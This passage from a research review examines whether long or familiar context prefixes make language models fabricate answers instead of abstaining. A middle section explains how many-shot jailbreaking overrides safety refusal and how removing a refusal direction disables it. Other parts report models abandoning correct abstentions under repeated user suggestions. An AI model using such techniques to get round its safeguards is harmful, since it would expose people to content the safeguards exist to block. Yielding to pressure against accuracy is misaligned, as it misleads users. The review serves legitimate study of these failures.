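Persuasion can also leave a model confident in a worse answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, followed a model's answer with a message urging it to reconsider. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by 10 to 20 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of questions, mainly because the model became overconfident. On one of those sets, it rose by about 9 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 5 points for Gemma 2 9B. A small additional network, trained to estimate confidence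 from the model's internal state, reduced the error after persuasion to 9 points or less for all three models.

The largest study of suggestions and abstention is *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026). It tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions after removing the correct answer from the options. At the first turn, a model chose between one wrong answer and "None of the Above", which counted as abstaining. At each later turn, the user offered another wrong answer and asked the model whether to keep its previous choice or switch. The model passed only if it chose "None of the Above" every time.

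For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure with the correct answer in place of "None of the Above". On the MedQA questions, models kept the correct answer to the end in 41.0% of cases on average, but kept an abstention in 25.0%. The study reports these as drops of 16.4 and 32.4 percentage points from the rates when a model saw all the options at once.

The second figure, 32.4 points, is doubtful. For every model and dataset, the published tables give abstentions the same starting rate as correct answers, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. The figure therefore seems to compare abstention in conversation with ordinary accuracy, not with abstention outside a conversation. The text also describes the starting abstention rates of some large models as close to or below chance, but the table puts them above 60%. The same doubt applies to the falls of 21 to 35 points reported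 for GPT-5.2.

The rates at the end of the conversation do not depend on the starting figures. The table shows GPT-5.2's final rates as percentages and how often it switched to a second wrong answer after abstaining on the first.

| Questions | Kept the correct answer | Kept the abstention | Switched to a second wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.8 | 69.5 | 4.2 |
| JAMA Clinical Challenges | 76.2 | 49.0 | 20.1 |
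| MedMCQA | 81.5 | 48.8 | 21.4 |

These figures can be used to estimate how much of the loss came from repeated suggestions. Let a be the share of questions on which the model abstained at the first turn and w the probability that it switches at each later turn. With three wrong answers there are two later turns, so the share of abstentions that last to the end is roughly

a(1 − w)².

On MedQA, GPT-5.2's final abstention rate of 69.5% and its 4.2% chance of switching at each later turn imply that it abstained on about 76% of the questions at the first turn. It failed to abstain on the other 24%, and later suggestions lowered its abstention rate by only about 6 points. On the other two sets, it failed to abstain on a little over 20% of the questions at the first turn, but later suggestions lowered the rate by 28 to 30 points. These estimates assume that the model is equally likely to switch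 at both later turns.

Switching is sometimes right, because a model should abandon "None of the Above" when the user suggests the correct answer. After abstaining on MedQA, GPT-5.2 accepted a correct suggestion 93.1% of the time, far more often than a wrong one. On average, models accepted correct suggestions 65.7% of the time and wrong ones 36.3%. Three Qwen3 models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, accepted both at nearly the same rate, just under 50%. Guo and colleagues attribute such switching to a tendency to agree with the user, but a rate close to one half looks more like guessing, since a model that always deferred would switch nearly every time.

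These results show that models easily stop abstaining when a user keeps proposing answers, but they don't show that familiar material has this effect. In every turn, the user proposed a new answer to the same question, whereas the athletes' prefix never proposes a sport for Orrelund. The experiments also did not include conversations in which the same number of turns covered other, well-known medical facts, a comparison needed to attribute a change in abstention to familiarity.

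Choosing "None of the Above" also differs from answering "I don't know", because it means ruling out the other options, which takes medical knowledge. A model that later accepts a plausible diagnosis may have misjudged the medicine without becoming less likely to say it doesn't know.

Pressure from a user can make abstention more common. Pagadala and colleagues also tested prompts in which the user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. When the passages lacked the answer, abstention rose by 41.3 percentage points in gpt-oss and 21.1 points in Qwen3.5, but hardly changed in Gemma. The request to confirm may account for much of the rise, because replying that it cannot confirm a claim counts as abstaining for a model.

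*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of pressure from that of the mere presence of earlier turns. It tested three small models on questions they had first answered correctly. With a full history of user pressure in the context, one model gave false answers to 17 of 46 questions, and the other two to 4 of 34 and 3 of 31. None of the models gave a false answer when the history contained only the question and a neutral reply saying that the assistant had noted it.

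## What many-shot jailbreaking shows about accumulated examples

Safety refusal is the best-documented example of a trained habit that a long context can override. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a model's context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, which makes the model more likely to comply with the next one. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) showed that this worked on the most widely used commercial models of the time. Anthropic's summary of the research, also titled *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), reports that a handful of examples usually failed to override the refusal, but runs of up to 256 could.

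A many-shot jailbreak and the forty questions about athletes both put a long run of answered requests before the target question. If the same process were at work in both, a well-measured law could predict how quickly a model becomes less likely to say it does not know.

### The power law

The law concerns loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful reply. The lower the loss, the more likely the reply, and a loss of zero means that the model is certain to give it. After n shots,

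loss = C·n^(−α) + K.

C is the part of the loss after one example that more examples can remove. The exponent α determines how quickly that part shrinks as the number of examples grows, and K is the loss that would remain no matter how many examples the model saw.

As a made-up illustration, let C be 4, α be 0.5 and K be 0. The loss is 4 after one example, 2 after four, 1 after sixteen and 0.5 after sixty-four. The probability of the harmful reply rises correspondingly from about 2% to 14%, 37% and 61%. Each halving of the loss requires quadrupling the number of examples, so the attack depends on a large context window.

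Anthropic found that performance on several harmless tasks improved with more examples along the same kind of power law as jailbreaks, and concluded that the power law is probably a general property of in-context learning. So if fabrications about invented athletes also followed a power law as the prefix grew, that would be evidence that the model was learning something from the prefix, but not that it was learning to disregard its own lack of knowledge.

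In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found the same relationship in Llama 3.1 8B with up to 48 examples. They disagree with the original study about whether further training can change α or only C, which matters for defences.

### Examples as evidence about a policy

One explanation treats the model as though it were reasoning by Bayes' rule. In training, the model has learned many ways of behaving, or policies, and the text in its context is evidence about which of them to follow. For two policies A and B,

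new odds of A = old odds of A × (probability of the examples under A ÷ probability of the examples under B).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Safety training makes the starting odds of a policy of complying with harmful requests very low. Each example of compliance raises those odds, because the example is much more probable under that policy than under a policy of refusing.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into a formula and tested it. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it agreed with various statements, after up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant had answered as, for example, a narcissist would. Their formula for the odds that the model adopts the personality after N examples is

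log odds = b + γN^(1−α).

The constant b stands for the model's initial leaning, and γ for the strength of the evidence. If this α were zero, every example would count equally. When it is positive, each new example adds less than the one before. Because probability is an S-shaped function of log odds, a steady build-up of evidence has little visible effect at first and then changes the model's behaviour quickly. The change passes the halfway point when

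N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model's internal state, which raised or lowered the log odds by a roughly constant amount, as changing b would. Across five personalities, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities in data not used to fit it. The predicted halfway points were nearly as accurate (0.97). These data came from other steering strengths in the same experiment, so the correlations show that the formula interpolates well but don't show that it would predict a new model's behaviour on a new task. In some other models, steering had no clear effect. The researchers also treated each personality as something the model either adopts or does not.

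The S-shape suggests that short tests could miss an effect on abstention. A prefix of ten questions might have no measurable effect even if a prefix of a hundred had a large one.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve directly from Bayes' rule. Let two policies have initial probabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂, and let them give each example the probabilities P₁ and P₂. After n examples, the probability of one more example of the same kind is

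p = (ρ₁P₁^(n+1) + ρ₂P₂^(n+1)) / (ρ₁P₁^n + ρ₂P₂^n).

This is a weighted average of P₁ and P₂ that gives more and more weight to the policy that better predicted the earlier examples. The researchers multiplied n by a constant in the version they fitted to data, because a real example may count for more or less than one full update.

Arora and colleagues compared the Bayesian curve with three others on seven chat models, from 1 to 405 billion weights. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian curve, 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve, and most of the differences between curves were not statistically significant. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that models use Bayesian reasoning, and the researchers do not claim to have proved this. The best support for the Bayesian curve comes from small models trained from scratch on artificial data. Given only the first 5% of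 each learning curve, the Bayesian curve predicted the rest with an average error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law.

The Bayesian curve has the advantage that its constants can be interpreted. Arora and colleagues fitted it to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that chat training had lowered the initial probability of unsafe behaviour, but the model could still learn that behaviour from examples. Enough examples brought the probability close to 1 in both versions. Training a model to abstain might similarly make a policy of answering everything unlikely at the start without removing it. Whether a prefix brings that policy back would then depend on what its examples are evidence for.

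### A toy case with two policies

In a toy case with invented figures, a model initially assigns 99% probability to a cautious policy, which abstains when the model does not know the answer, and 1% to a policy that answers everything. The starting odds of answering everything are therefore 1:99.

If the earlier questions are all about athletes as famous as Serena Williams, both policies would have answered every one of them. So the likelihood ratio for each question is 1, and the odds stay at 1:99 however many questions there are. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from them about what to do when asked about Tavish Orrelund.

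Now suppose that the questions are harder. The cautious policy would have abstained on 20% of them, and the model cannot tell which. An answer has a probability of 1 under the first policy and 0.8 under the cautious one, so each answered turn multiplies the odds by 1/0.8, or 1.25. After n turns the odds are

(1/99) × 1.25^n,

which makes the probability of answering everything about 7% after 9 turns, 47% after 20 and 99% after 40. The answerable history that made GPT-4o-mini abstain less resembles this case more than the first, since the model got over a quarter of such questions wrong.

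The 99% figure comes from counting every turn at full weight. If evidence accumulated with the discount that Bigelow and colleagues describe, and α were 0.5, forty turns would count as about 6.3, the square root of forty, and the probability would be 4%. How strongly a model discounts repeated evidence may therefore matter as much as how many questions it has answered.

The calculation also ignores whether the answers are right. A policy that answers everything will usually be wrong when it has to guess. If it guesses correctly on a tenth of the questions that the cautious policy would decline, it answers 82% of all questions correctly, compared with 80% for the cautious policy. If the model can recognise the answers as correct, each one multiplies the odds of the answer-everything policy by only 0.82/0.80, or 1.025, and forty of them raise its probability from 1% to less than 3%. Models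 can usually check answers about familiar material, so a run of correct ones should raise that probability only slightly.

An abstention is much stronger evidence than an answered turn. If the first policy abstains 1% of the time and the cautious one 20%, a single abstention divides the odds favoring the first policy by 20, which cancels the effect of about fourteen answered turns. Real models evidently depart from this ideal, since even a mixed history lowered GPT-4o-mini's abstention rate somewhat.

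### Where the comparison with jailbreaking breaks down

Jailbreaking examples show the behaviour that safety training was meant to suppress. Suppose a safe assistant would comply with a harmful request 1% of the time and an unsafe one always would. A single example of compliance then multiplies the odds that the assistant is unsafe by 100. If those odds start at 1:99, one example makes the safe and unsafe assistants about equally likely. Actual models comply only after many more examples, which suggests that they treat each example as far weaker evidence than it is in this calculation.

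By contrast, training a model to abstain when it does not know should encourage a correct answer about Usain Bolt. A closer equivalent of a jailbreak would be forty questions about invented athletes, each followed by a confident answer naming a sport when the assistant should have abstained. On the two-policy account, these examples should quickly make the model less willing to abstain, and examples about famous athletes should have no effect. If the examples about famous athletes had nearly as large an effect, the cause would more likely be a spreading signal of recognition or the copying of words than a reasonable inference from them.

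But the two policies may not account for the form of the answers, which is the clearest pattern in the prefix. Forty replies of one or two words are strong evidence for a policy of giving only the name of a sport, which leaves no way to abstain. If a model's usual chat style would produce such a bare reply half of the time, each example doubles the odds of the sport-only policy relative to the usual style, and ten examples multiply them by about a thousand.

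The prefix might therefore make the model answer about Orrelund without giving it any evidence that caution is unwanted. An experimenter could test this by writing the forty answers as full sentences in the model's ordinary style. If the format is responsible, the model should abstain more often with this version than with the original prefix.

The comparison also gives no clear prediction about the effect of model size. Anthropic reports that many-shot jailbreaking often needs fewer examples in larger models, probably because they learn better from context. Such models should pick up the format of the answers sooner, but they should also be better at recognising that answers to easy questions are no reason to guess at hard ones.

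### Whether safety refusal and abstention share a mechanism

The findings on jailbreaking would be more relevant to abstention if refusing harmful requests and abstaining depended on the same internal mechanism, because text that weakened one might then weaken the other. To check, researchers compute a direction for each behavior by subtracting the model's average internal state on requests it should answer from its average on requests it should decline. They then compare the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

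Measurements disagree on how similar a model's directions for safety refusal and missing knowledge are. Aaliyan's *Two Refusals or One* found an average similarity of 0.049 across layers in Llama 3.1 8B, with a maximum of 0.183. Son and colleagues found a similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models, at the layer where the directions agreed most. Classifiers they trained to detect safety refusals also correctly sorted 80% to 86% of requests by whether the model lacked the knowledge to answer, but those trained on missing knowledge were right for only 58% to 63% of requests on safety, where guessing would give 50%.

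In the models that Son and colleagues studied, refusals for missing knowledge and refusals for safety diverged sharply only in the last few layers. In those layers, the direction for missing knowledge promoted words such as "presently", while the one for safety promoted words such as "illegal" and "privacy". They suggest that a model first settles on refusing and then specifies why. If they are right, a prefix that made the model less likely to settle on refusing would reduce both kinds of refusal.

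The choice of prompts probably explains much of the disagreement. Son and colleagues took both kinds of request from the same templates and kept only those that all six models declined or answered as intended. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) used factual questions for missing knowledge and instructions for safety. They found a similarity of only 0.19 in Qwen3-4B, even though they paired each request the model should decline with a closely matched one it should answer.

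Checking whether the model still abstains after researchers disable safety refusal is a more direct and important test than measuring similarity. When Aaliyan removed the safety direction, safety refusals fell from 98% to 16%, while abstention rose from 82% to 88%, a change that was not statistically significant. However, removing the direction for missing knowledge had only a weak effect, so that direction may not capture what makes the model abstain.

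Itai and colleagues found that weakening the safety direction in Qwen3-4B also made the model abstain less on questions about fictional people and works. When asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*, the model originally reasoned that it could not recall such a character and asked for clarification. After the intervention, it answered that the actress was Emily Lacey, who is also fictional. A small overlap between directions can evidently be enough for one kind of refusal to affect the other, at least under strong steering.

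*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) suggests that different kinds of refusal partly overlap. The study compared the directions for eleven kinds of refusal, most of which had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect, making the models decline more harmful and harmless requests. Removing the safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, had no definite answer or exceeded their abilities. These categories are close to missing knowledge but do not include questions about invented people.

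A model can also recognise that a question has no answer without refusing it. In *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) studied impossible problems in mathematics and programming, such as finding the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined. In eleven models with up to 70 billion weights, a single direction separated impossible problems from possible ones with an average AUROC of 0.94, yet the models often gave an answer anyway. This direction's average similarity to the one for safety refusal was 0.24, and only 0.087 after the researchers removed variation common to the answerable problems. Recognising a broken rule of arithmetic may differ from failing to recognise a name, so this result is a weaker guide to what would happen with Orrelund.

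Safety refusal and abstention seem to share some mechanisms, but how much they share varies with the model and the type of question. None of these experiments used a long run of examples before the request, so they don't show whether many-shot jailbreaking acts on the shared mechanisms. Even if it does, that would not by itself mean that harmless questions about athletes could weaken them.

### Calibration as examples accumulate

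More examples do not always make a model overconfident. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave early Llama models up to eight examples of a task and measured their calibration error. The table shows the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy and its calibration error, which ranges from 0 to 1 (lower is better).

| Task | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples | Accuracy, none to 8 |
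|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 37.0% to 85.5% |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.112 | 0.080 | 60.7% to 96.4% |
| Commonsense questions | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.283 | 0.289 | 35.6% to 65.3% |

One example greatly improved calibration on news topics. On reviews, the first example doubled the calibration error, but further examples brought it back to its original level. On the commonsense questions, for which the model also wrote an explanation before each answer, calibration error remained high even as accuracy nearly doubled.

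Adding different examples improved the 7-billion-weight model's calibration, but repeating one example made it worse. The model's calibration error was 0.098 with one example review and 0.064 with eight different ones. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a single example instead, the error rose to 0.111 or 0.219, depending on how they repeated it. In the worse case, accuracy also fell, from 74% to 61%. Forty questions that differ only in the athlete's name might therefore act more like repetition than forty varied questions would.

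Results for more recent models are also mixed. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) found that adding examples usually made models more accurate but, on average, only slightly better calibrated. On a test of when to use a software tool, calibration worsened while accuracy stayed about the same.

The examples still contain useful information about how far to trust the model. Dhar and colleagues trained a small network to compare the model's prediction for each example with the correct label, then adjust the model's confidence in its final answer. With randomly chosen examples, this lowered average calibration error from 25.7% to 7.2% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and from 12.2% to 4.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

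The athletes could cause a method of this kind to overestimate how reliable the model's next answer is. The model would have predicted all forty sports correctly, but success on famous athletes does not show that it is reliable on an invented one. If models make a similar inference from their earlier successes, familiar material could raise their confidence about Orrelund, even though the two-policy account predicts no change.

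Another difference is that the tasks in both studies have a correct answer among the available options, while the question about Orrelund does not. Examples can improve calibration on such tasks by raising accuracy to match the model's confidence, as probably happened with the reviews. Examples cannot make the model more accurate about which sport Orrelund played, so any confidence it gains in a particular sport is error.

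## Whether length alone makes models fabricate more

Forty short questions about athletes take up about a thousand tokens, but people often ask models to answer questions from material that can be a hundred times as long, such as a folder of contracts or a patient's medical history. Many models fabricate more often as these contexts grow. But a longer context usually contains more of everything, including familiar material, so it is hard to tell whether length itself is the cause.

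### Questions about things that do not exist

The largest study of fabrication at different lengths is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), which used 172 billion tokens. It tested 35 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on simulated business documents. All 35 received contexts of about 32,000 tokens (32K), 26 also received 128K, and 11 received 200K. Each model answered the questions eight times at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words).

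*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) introduced the method, called RIKER. A program fills a database with invented facts, such as who rents which property, from whom and for how much, and then uses templates to write leases containing them. Most tests instead start from existing documents and rely on people to work out the answers. Because RIKER's database contains everything that is true in the simulated world, the researcher knows which questions have no answer. No model can have memorised the documents, and grading requires neither a person nor another model.

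Some of the unanswerable questions, like the one about Tavish Orrelund, ask about people or organisations that appear in none of the documents. Others ask for a detail that a particular document leaves out. The fabrication rate is the percentage of all these questions that the model gets wrong. The table gives this rate for nine of the models, each at the temperature at which it performed best.

| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
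|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19 | 3.19 | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55 | 7.22 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27 | 10.42 | 46.73 |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 25.30 | 29.79 | 26.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98 | 32.15 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.67 | 53.89 | not tested |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.44 | 52.22 | 52.09 |

Among the 11 models tested at all three lengths, the average fabrication rate rose from 23.6% at 32K to 26.6% at 128K and 39.1% at 200K, and all 11 fabricated more at 200K than at 32K. The lowest rate of any model rose from 1.19% at 32K to 3.19% at 128K and at least 10% at 200K, but these minimums exaggerate the effect of length because GLM 4.5 and several other strong models were not tested at 200K.

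GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7 account for much of the last jump. GLM 4.6's fabrication rate rose from 7.04% to 13.75% to 71.62% at the temperatures that gave it the best overall accuracy. Without these two models, the averages rise less and more steadily, from 26.3% to 29.8% to 34.8%.

Nineteen of the 26 models fabricated more at 128K than at 32K and seven fabricated less, with a median rise of 3.8 percentage points. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, since one model's rate differed by 2.4 points between two servers of the same type. The choice of model matters far more than context length, although Roig calls length the strongest driver of increased fabrication. At 32K alone, the models' rates range from 1.19% to 78.27%.

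The exceptions do not clearly show greater caution. Llama 3.1 8B fabricated less at 128K, but its overall accuracy also fell, from 54.1% to 44.2%. At a temperature of zero, 14% of its replies at that length got stuck in endless loops, and a reply that never reaches an answer may not count as a fabrication. GLM 4.7 is harder to explain. Its fabrication rate fell by about six points between 32K and 128K, while its overall accuracy dropped only slightly. The fabrication rate then more than quadrupled at 200K, so testing only up to 128K would have suggested that this model fabricates less in longer contexts.

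### Why finding facts and refusing to invent them come apart

Roig uses "grounding" to mean a model's accuracy on questions that a single document answers. A model that is good at finding facts is often not good at noticing when they are missing. At a context length of 32K, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B had nearly the same grounding score, 91.5% and 90.2%, but GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers to 3.4% of the unanswerable questions and Llama 3.1 70B to 49.5%.

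To report a tenant's rent, a model needs to find one matching passage, but if the tenant does not exist, it has to conclude that no passage matches and say so instead of giving the rent from the closest one. A program that always returned the closest match could answer every answerable question correctly and still fabricate answers to all the unanswerable ones.

Training probably explains much of the difference between models. Fabrication rates were more closely associated with the developer than with model size, and the Llama 3 models had high rates at both 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Roig infers that some developers train specifically against fabrication. This fits the evidence from Bielik, which almost never abstained even though its internal signals distinguished famous names from invented ones.

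At 200K, GLM 4.6's grounding fell from 94.8% to 57.9% while its fabrication rate rose tenfold. If the model had only become readier to answer, it would have found at least as many facts as before, so it had also become worse at telling which questions the documents answered. Such a sudden collapse looks more like a model reaching the limit of what it can read than like a gradual decline.

### Closed models

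Roig's study covers only open-weight models available at the end of 2025. In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) tested three closed models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They inserted invented facts into Honoré de Balzac's novels and varied the amount of text from 10% to 100% of each model's context window. Some questions were about things the text did not mention. The table shows the percentage of these on which the models avoided fabricating, and how often they found facts that were present. The "strict" prompt told the models to reply "Not mentioned" when the text gave no answer and not to make anything up.

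| Model and prompt | No fabrication, all lengths | No fabrication, full window | Facts found, all lengths | Facts found, full window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ordinary | 86.5 | 86.0 | 98.4 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, strict | 87.0 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, ordinary | 74.1 | 73.0 | 96.4 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, strict | 89.8 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 72.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ordinary | 83.2 | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.0 |
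| Claude Haiku 4.5, strict | 82.4 | 77.0 | 78.8 | 67.0 |

Filling the window hardly changed how often Gemini and GPT-5 mini fabricated. Claude Haiku did somewhat worse, but each full-window figure seems to be based on only about 100 replies, so a five-point drop could be chance. The comparison also understates any change, because the baseline is an average over all lengths, including the longest.

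With the strict prompt, GPT-5 mini's main problem was false abstention. At full length, it missed 28% of the facts in the text, often because it answered that the text did not mention them. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili warn that a high score for avoiding fabrication can hide this problem.

Balzac's novels are probably familiar to these models, so this result is more relevant to erosion than Roig's. Adding a lot of familiar text raised fabrication little, if at all. But every version of the test included some of the novels, so the test cannot show how the first few pages affect fabrication. The three models were also the smaller, cheaper ones in their families, and all are well behind the leading models of December 2026.

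### What grows along with the context

The documents in RIKER describe one coherent world, where the same people and organisations recur and their relationships stay consistent. Going from 32K to 200K tokens gives the model roughly six times as much of this related material. Suppose the model is asked what rent Maria Delgado pays, but she isn't in any of the leases. A set of 20 leases might contain no similar names, while a set of 120 might include a Mario Delgado and a Maria Salgado. The model then has more to check before it can report that she is missing, and more rents that it could wrongly give as hers.

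A longer context also contains more leases with the same layout and more mentions of the same landlords, so an invented tenant may seem to fit with what the model has already read. Length, search difficulty and familiarity therefore increase together, and the fabrication rate cannot show which of them matters. Familiarity here also differs from familiarity in the prefix about athletes, because the model learned about Serena Williams in training but could only have encountered RIKER's landlords in the documents.

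A study of medical histories shows the same difficulty by shortening the context. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) gave four small models 1,000 questions about simulated patients, whose histories averaged about 35,000 tokens and covered 17 to 64 hospital admissions each. For 286 of the questions, the history did not support the premise, and the correct response was to reject the premise or say that the history gave no answer.

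The models saw either the full history or a selection of at most 7,000 tokens. One selection contained only the most recent admissions. Another, called semantic retrieval, contained short facts chosen for their similarity to the question. A separate model had extracted these facts from each admission. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model handled correctly.

| Model | Full history | Recent admissions | Semantic retrieval |
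|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 16.8 | 8.7 | 18.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.1 | 59.1 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.9 | 21.3 | 26.9 |
| GLM-4 9B | 12.2 | 33.6 | 26.2 |
| Average | 14.8 | 30.7 | 33.5 |

On average, correct abstention more than doubled with a shorter context, but Mistral accounts for much of the gap. Given the full history, it produced a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions, and the researchers counted the rest as wrong. Without Mistral, the average is 14.0% with the full history and 23.9% with semantic retrieval. Qwen3 gained almost nothing from semantic retrieval and did worse with recent admissions alone.

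A shorter context can also make a model abstain more by leaving out information it needs. With semantic retrieval, GLM-4's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 63.3% to 47.8%, and Llama's fell from 52.1% to 41.6%. Combining a fifth of the original text with some extracted facts worked better, raising GLM-4's score on unanswerable questions from 12.2% to 30.8% and Llama's from 12.9% to 25.9%. Both models also did slightly better on answerable questions, so they had become better at telling the two kinds of question apart, not just more cautious.

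Even this improvement may not come from length. Each unanswerable question was based on admissions that nearly supported it, and a selection of recent admissions often leaves these out. Selecting admissions by similarity to the question probably keeps many of them, so their removal is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. But selecting by similarity also removes most of the unrelated admissions, which makes the search easier as well as the context shorter.

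### Adding length without adding content

Adding filler comes closer to isolating the effect of length. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted up to 30,000 tokens of it between the information and the question in short mathematics, general knowledge and programming problems. With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the information exactly for 970 of 1,000 general knowledge problems, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

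The effect remained when blank space replaced the essays, and when masking prevented the model from attending to the filler at all. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy on general knowledge fell by 21.1 percentage points and Mistral 7B's by 11.8. The only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the information and the question. For Orrelund, such a distance would matter mainly if the instruction to admit ignorance came at the start of the context.

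In the version closest to the athletes' prefix, Du and colleagues put the blank space first and kept the information next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. Most drops in the closed models were much smaller, but one Claude model's accuracy on general knowledge fell from 82.2% to 14.6% when the blank space came between the information and the question. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Such replies, which may include abstentions, lower accuracy just as wrong answers do.

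How much a longer context lowers accuracy depends on the task. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, placed text from other questions around a passage containing the answer. When the context grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 30.5% on questions that require several facts, but only from 63.5% to 57.0% on questions that require one.

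They compare this with a simple model of diluted attention. If attention were spread evenly over the context, a relevant passage of s tokens in a context of L tokens would receive a share of

s / L,

and the chance of using k pieces of evidence successfully would be proportional to (s / L)^k. For s = 256 and L = 2,048, the share is one eighth, and for two pieces of evidence the second figure is one sixty-fourth. GPT-4.1 did far better than this, so its attention was evidently selective. The unfamiliarity of Orrelund's name is a single piece of evidence located in the question itself, so dilution by a long prefix should affect it less than evidence scattered over several documents.

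In *General Decision Models* (2026), two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, also lost accuracy on contexts beyond 16,000 tokens. But all these accuracy tests used questions that had answers, so they do not measure abstention.

### Length and confidence

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) measured a model's confidence, which is closer to the decision to answer. They took the reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written for a set of mathematics problems and cut off the last 64 tokens. They then asked the model how confident it was, keeping the reasoning the same but varying how much text from Shakespeare's plays came before the problem. The model gave its highest confidence rating to 62.0% of these solutions with no added text, 68.0% after 128 tokens of Shakespeare and 90.4% after about 16,000.

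The added text was irrelevant to the mathematics, so it gave the model no reason to become more confident. But this does not show that the model became overconfident. A smaller model solved about 95% of the same problem set, so most of the solutions were probably correct and the higher ratings may have been more accurate.

The models also checked their work less. When Rodionov and colleagues had Qwen3-32B continue the same unfinished reasoning with and without the long text, it stopped reasoning within 64 tokens in 46% of cases with the text and 21% without it. With the text, "maybe" appeared in 9% of continuations, down from 23%, and "wait" in 5%, down from 11%. A few hundred tokens of distracting text shortened the reasoning of a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, by 18%. The forty questions about athletes are longer than that, so even this prefix might shorten the reasoning in which a model would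 notice that it had never heard of Orrelund.

Shorter reasoning came with lower accuracy on hard problems. With the long text, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 73.8% to 64.0%, although Gemini 3 Flash lost only 2.5 points.

This experiment is the best evidence that an irrelevant prefix can raise a model's confidence, but it does not isolate length. The prefix came from Shakespeare's plays, which are among the texts that language models know best, so either its length or its familiarity could have raised the confidence. Repeating the experiment with blank space, and with plays that a program invented, would help separate the two effects.

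### Safety refusals moved in opposite directions

If length weakened every trained habit of declining, safety refusals should also become rarer in long contexts. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested this with agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as web search. They gave the agents harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to about half its original level according to the results section. GPT-5's rate stayed high at every length tested.

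The agents also did worse on harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens, and Grok's fell to zero. So a refusal may come from confusion, as Hadeliya and colleagues suspect, and an agent that stops refusing may still be unable to carry out the harmful task. The refusal rates are therefore poor evidence of whether the agents' safety training had weakened.

On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano performed best when the added text was fiction and worst when it described other tasks. Performance also declined more slowly when the random text came before the task, as a prefix would, than when it came after. Random tokens contain no familiar material, so the opposite changes in refusal at least show that length can affect models differently without it.

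### Separating evidence from bias

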